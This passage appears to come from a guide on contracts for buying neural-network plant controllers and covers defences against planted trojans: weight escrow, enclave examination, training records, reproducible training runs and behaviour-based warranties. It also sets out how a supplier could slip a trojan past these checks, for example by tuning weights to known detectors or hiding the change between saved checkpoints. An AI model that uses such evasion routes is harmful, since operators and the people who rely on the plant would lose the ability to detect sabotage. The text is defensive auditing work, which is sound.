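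Suppliers will say that urgent security patches can't wait for a full test. Separate hashes for the weights and the surrounding program solve part of this problem. If a patch to the communication software leaves the weights and control code unchanged, the operator can install it after a shorter test. The Cyber Resilience Act will support this arrangement by requiring manufacturers to deliver security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. A trojan hidden in the patched program could still alter commands, so the shorter test should compare commands before and after the patch.

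### Weights in the hands of a third party

If the supplier refuses to show the operator the weights, a third party can examine them. The examiner can search with gradients, look for unusual code and compare the weights with those of other networks. There are three common arrangements:

- Under a confidentiality agreement, an independent laboratory receives the weights or works at the supplier's premises.
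- In escrow, a neutral company stores the weights and releases them when a stated event occurs.
- In a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor runs the examination without showing the weights to anyone.

Escrow contracts often release software if the supplier goes bankrupt. To help investigate suspected trojans, the contract should also require release of the controller's weights to an examiner if the operator can reproduce a dangerous command. Escrow also keeps a supplier from quietly replacing the evidence after an incident, provided someone checked that the stored and installed files had the same hash.

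Both sides must agree on what the program in an enclave may report. A network of 100,000 weights occupies about 400,000 bytes at 32 bits per weight, so a 10,000-byte report could contain at most 2.5% of the weights in raw form. The enclave can also certify which program it ran and the hash of the weights it examined.

A supplier who wants to approve the program beforehand also learns how to evade it. The order of steps can prevent this:

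1. The supplier hands over the hash of the final weights.
2. The examiner reveals the detection program.
3. The supplier checks that the program's report cannot leak too much.
4. The enclave confirms the hash and runs the program.

After the first step, the supplier can no longer adapt the weights to the detector, but it may already have prepared for the published methods. The examination can also miss trojans in obfuscated networks. It can miss any trojan outside the files the examiner receives, so the operator should insist that the package include the complete control program, from the sensor inputs to the command.

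Suppliers often object that weights are their most valuable trade secret. Annex VII of the EU AI Act already allows an assessor to see them when other means of verification have proved insufficient, while protecting trade secrets. A private contract can provide the same access and protection without that condition.

### Training records

Training records should identify the data, simulator, scoring rule, software versions and outside components, as well as the people who could change them. An auditor can use the records to choose tests for conditions that rarely occurred in training and to see which outside components need separate inspection.

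Records are weak evidence when the supplier is dishonest, because it can leave out the step that planted the trojan. An honest supplier's records may also show nothing wrong if the corrupted component came from elsewhere or the trojan relies on correctly labelled examples.

An auditor can inspect the training data at the supplier's premises, and the operator can receive a summary with the hash of each data set. This addresses the usual objection that the data may belong to other customers. Any supplier of high-risk AI in the EU will have to describe its training data for the authorities anyway, so sharing that description with the customer should add little work. An operator who contributed plant data, as ENEOS did, can ask for the exact version used in training.

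### Evidence that the model came from the declared run

A supplier could show an auditor clean training records and deliver a different model. To rule this out, someone has to repeat the training or check a proof of it. The contract can set out the following procedure:

1. The supplier hands over hashes of the training data, code and simulator.
2. The operator sends a random number, which determines all the random choices in training.
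3. The supplier trains the controller and saves the weights at regular intervals.
4. An examiner repeats the training and compares the final hash with that of the delivered model.

The random number must come after the hashes. Otherwise, the supplier could try many versions of the data until one produced a useful flaw with that number. Letting the operator choose the number also blocks Goldwasser and colleagues' attack on random Fourier features.

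Repeating only part of the training saves time but provides much less protection. If the supplier saves the weights 1,000 times and inserts a trojan between two of those points, an examiner who repeats 100 randomly chosen intervals has a 10% chance of including the one with the trojan. Checking the intervals with the largest weight changes improves the odds, unless the attacker spreads the change over many intervals. For a controller with 100,000 weights, repeating the whole run is usually practical. For very large models, zero-knowledge proofs can show that a computation followed stated rules without revealing the data, but they still take far more computing than the training itself.

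A supplier's training software may give slightly different results each time, but most training software has settings that make results repeatable on the same type of hardware. These settings slow training somewhat, which is acceptable for a small controller. The contract should specify them before training starts, because nobody can add them afterwards.

A matching hash proves that the declared process produced the delivered weights, but if the simulator or the data contained the trojan, the repeated run will reproduce it. The hash also does not cover code that the supplier later adds around the network.

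### Warranties that do not depend on intent

An operator who finds a bad command can rarely prove that someone planted it. The contract should therefore define a breach by what the controller does. For instance, the supplier could guarantee that the controller's command stays within an agreed band around the reference controller's command whenever the controller starts from a reset state and the listed inputs stay in their permitted ranges. A single reproducible counterexample would entitle the operator to a repair, a refund or release of the weights from escrow.

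The supplier will want exceptions for harmless differences, such as a slightly different switching point. The two sides can agree in advance on a tolerance and on a test for whether a larger difference is dangerous, such as whether it leads to an overflow in simulation. The warranty won't detect anything by itself, but with it the operator doesn't have to prove sabotage.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may soon give people outside the contract more rights. It covers software and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. If a pump controller floods someone's home, that person can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, once they have made a plausible case. The court must protect trade secrets, but it could require documents that the water company failed to obtain. Only private individuals can claim compensation under the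 directive, so the water company still has to rely on its contract or on national law.
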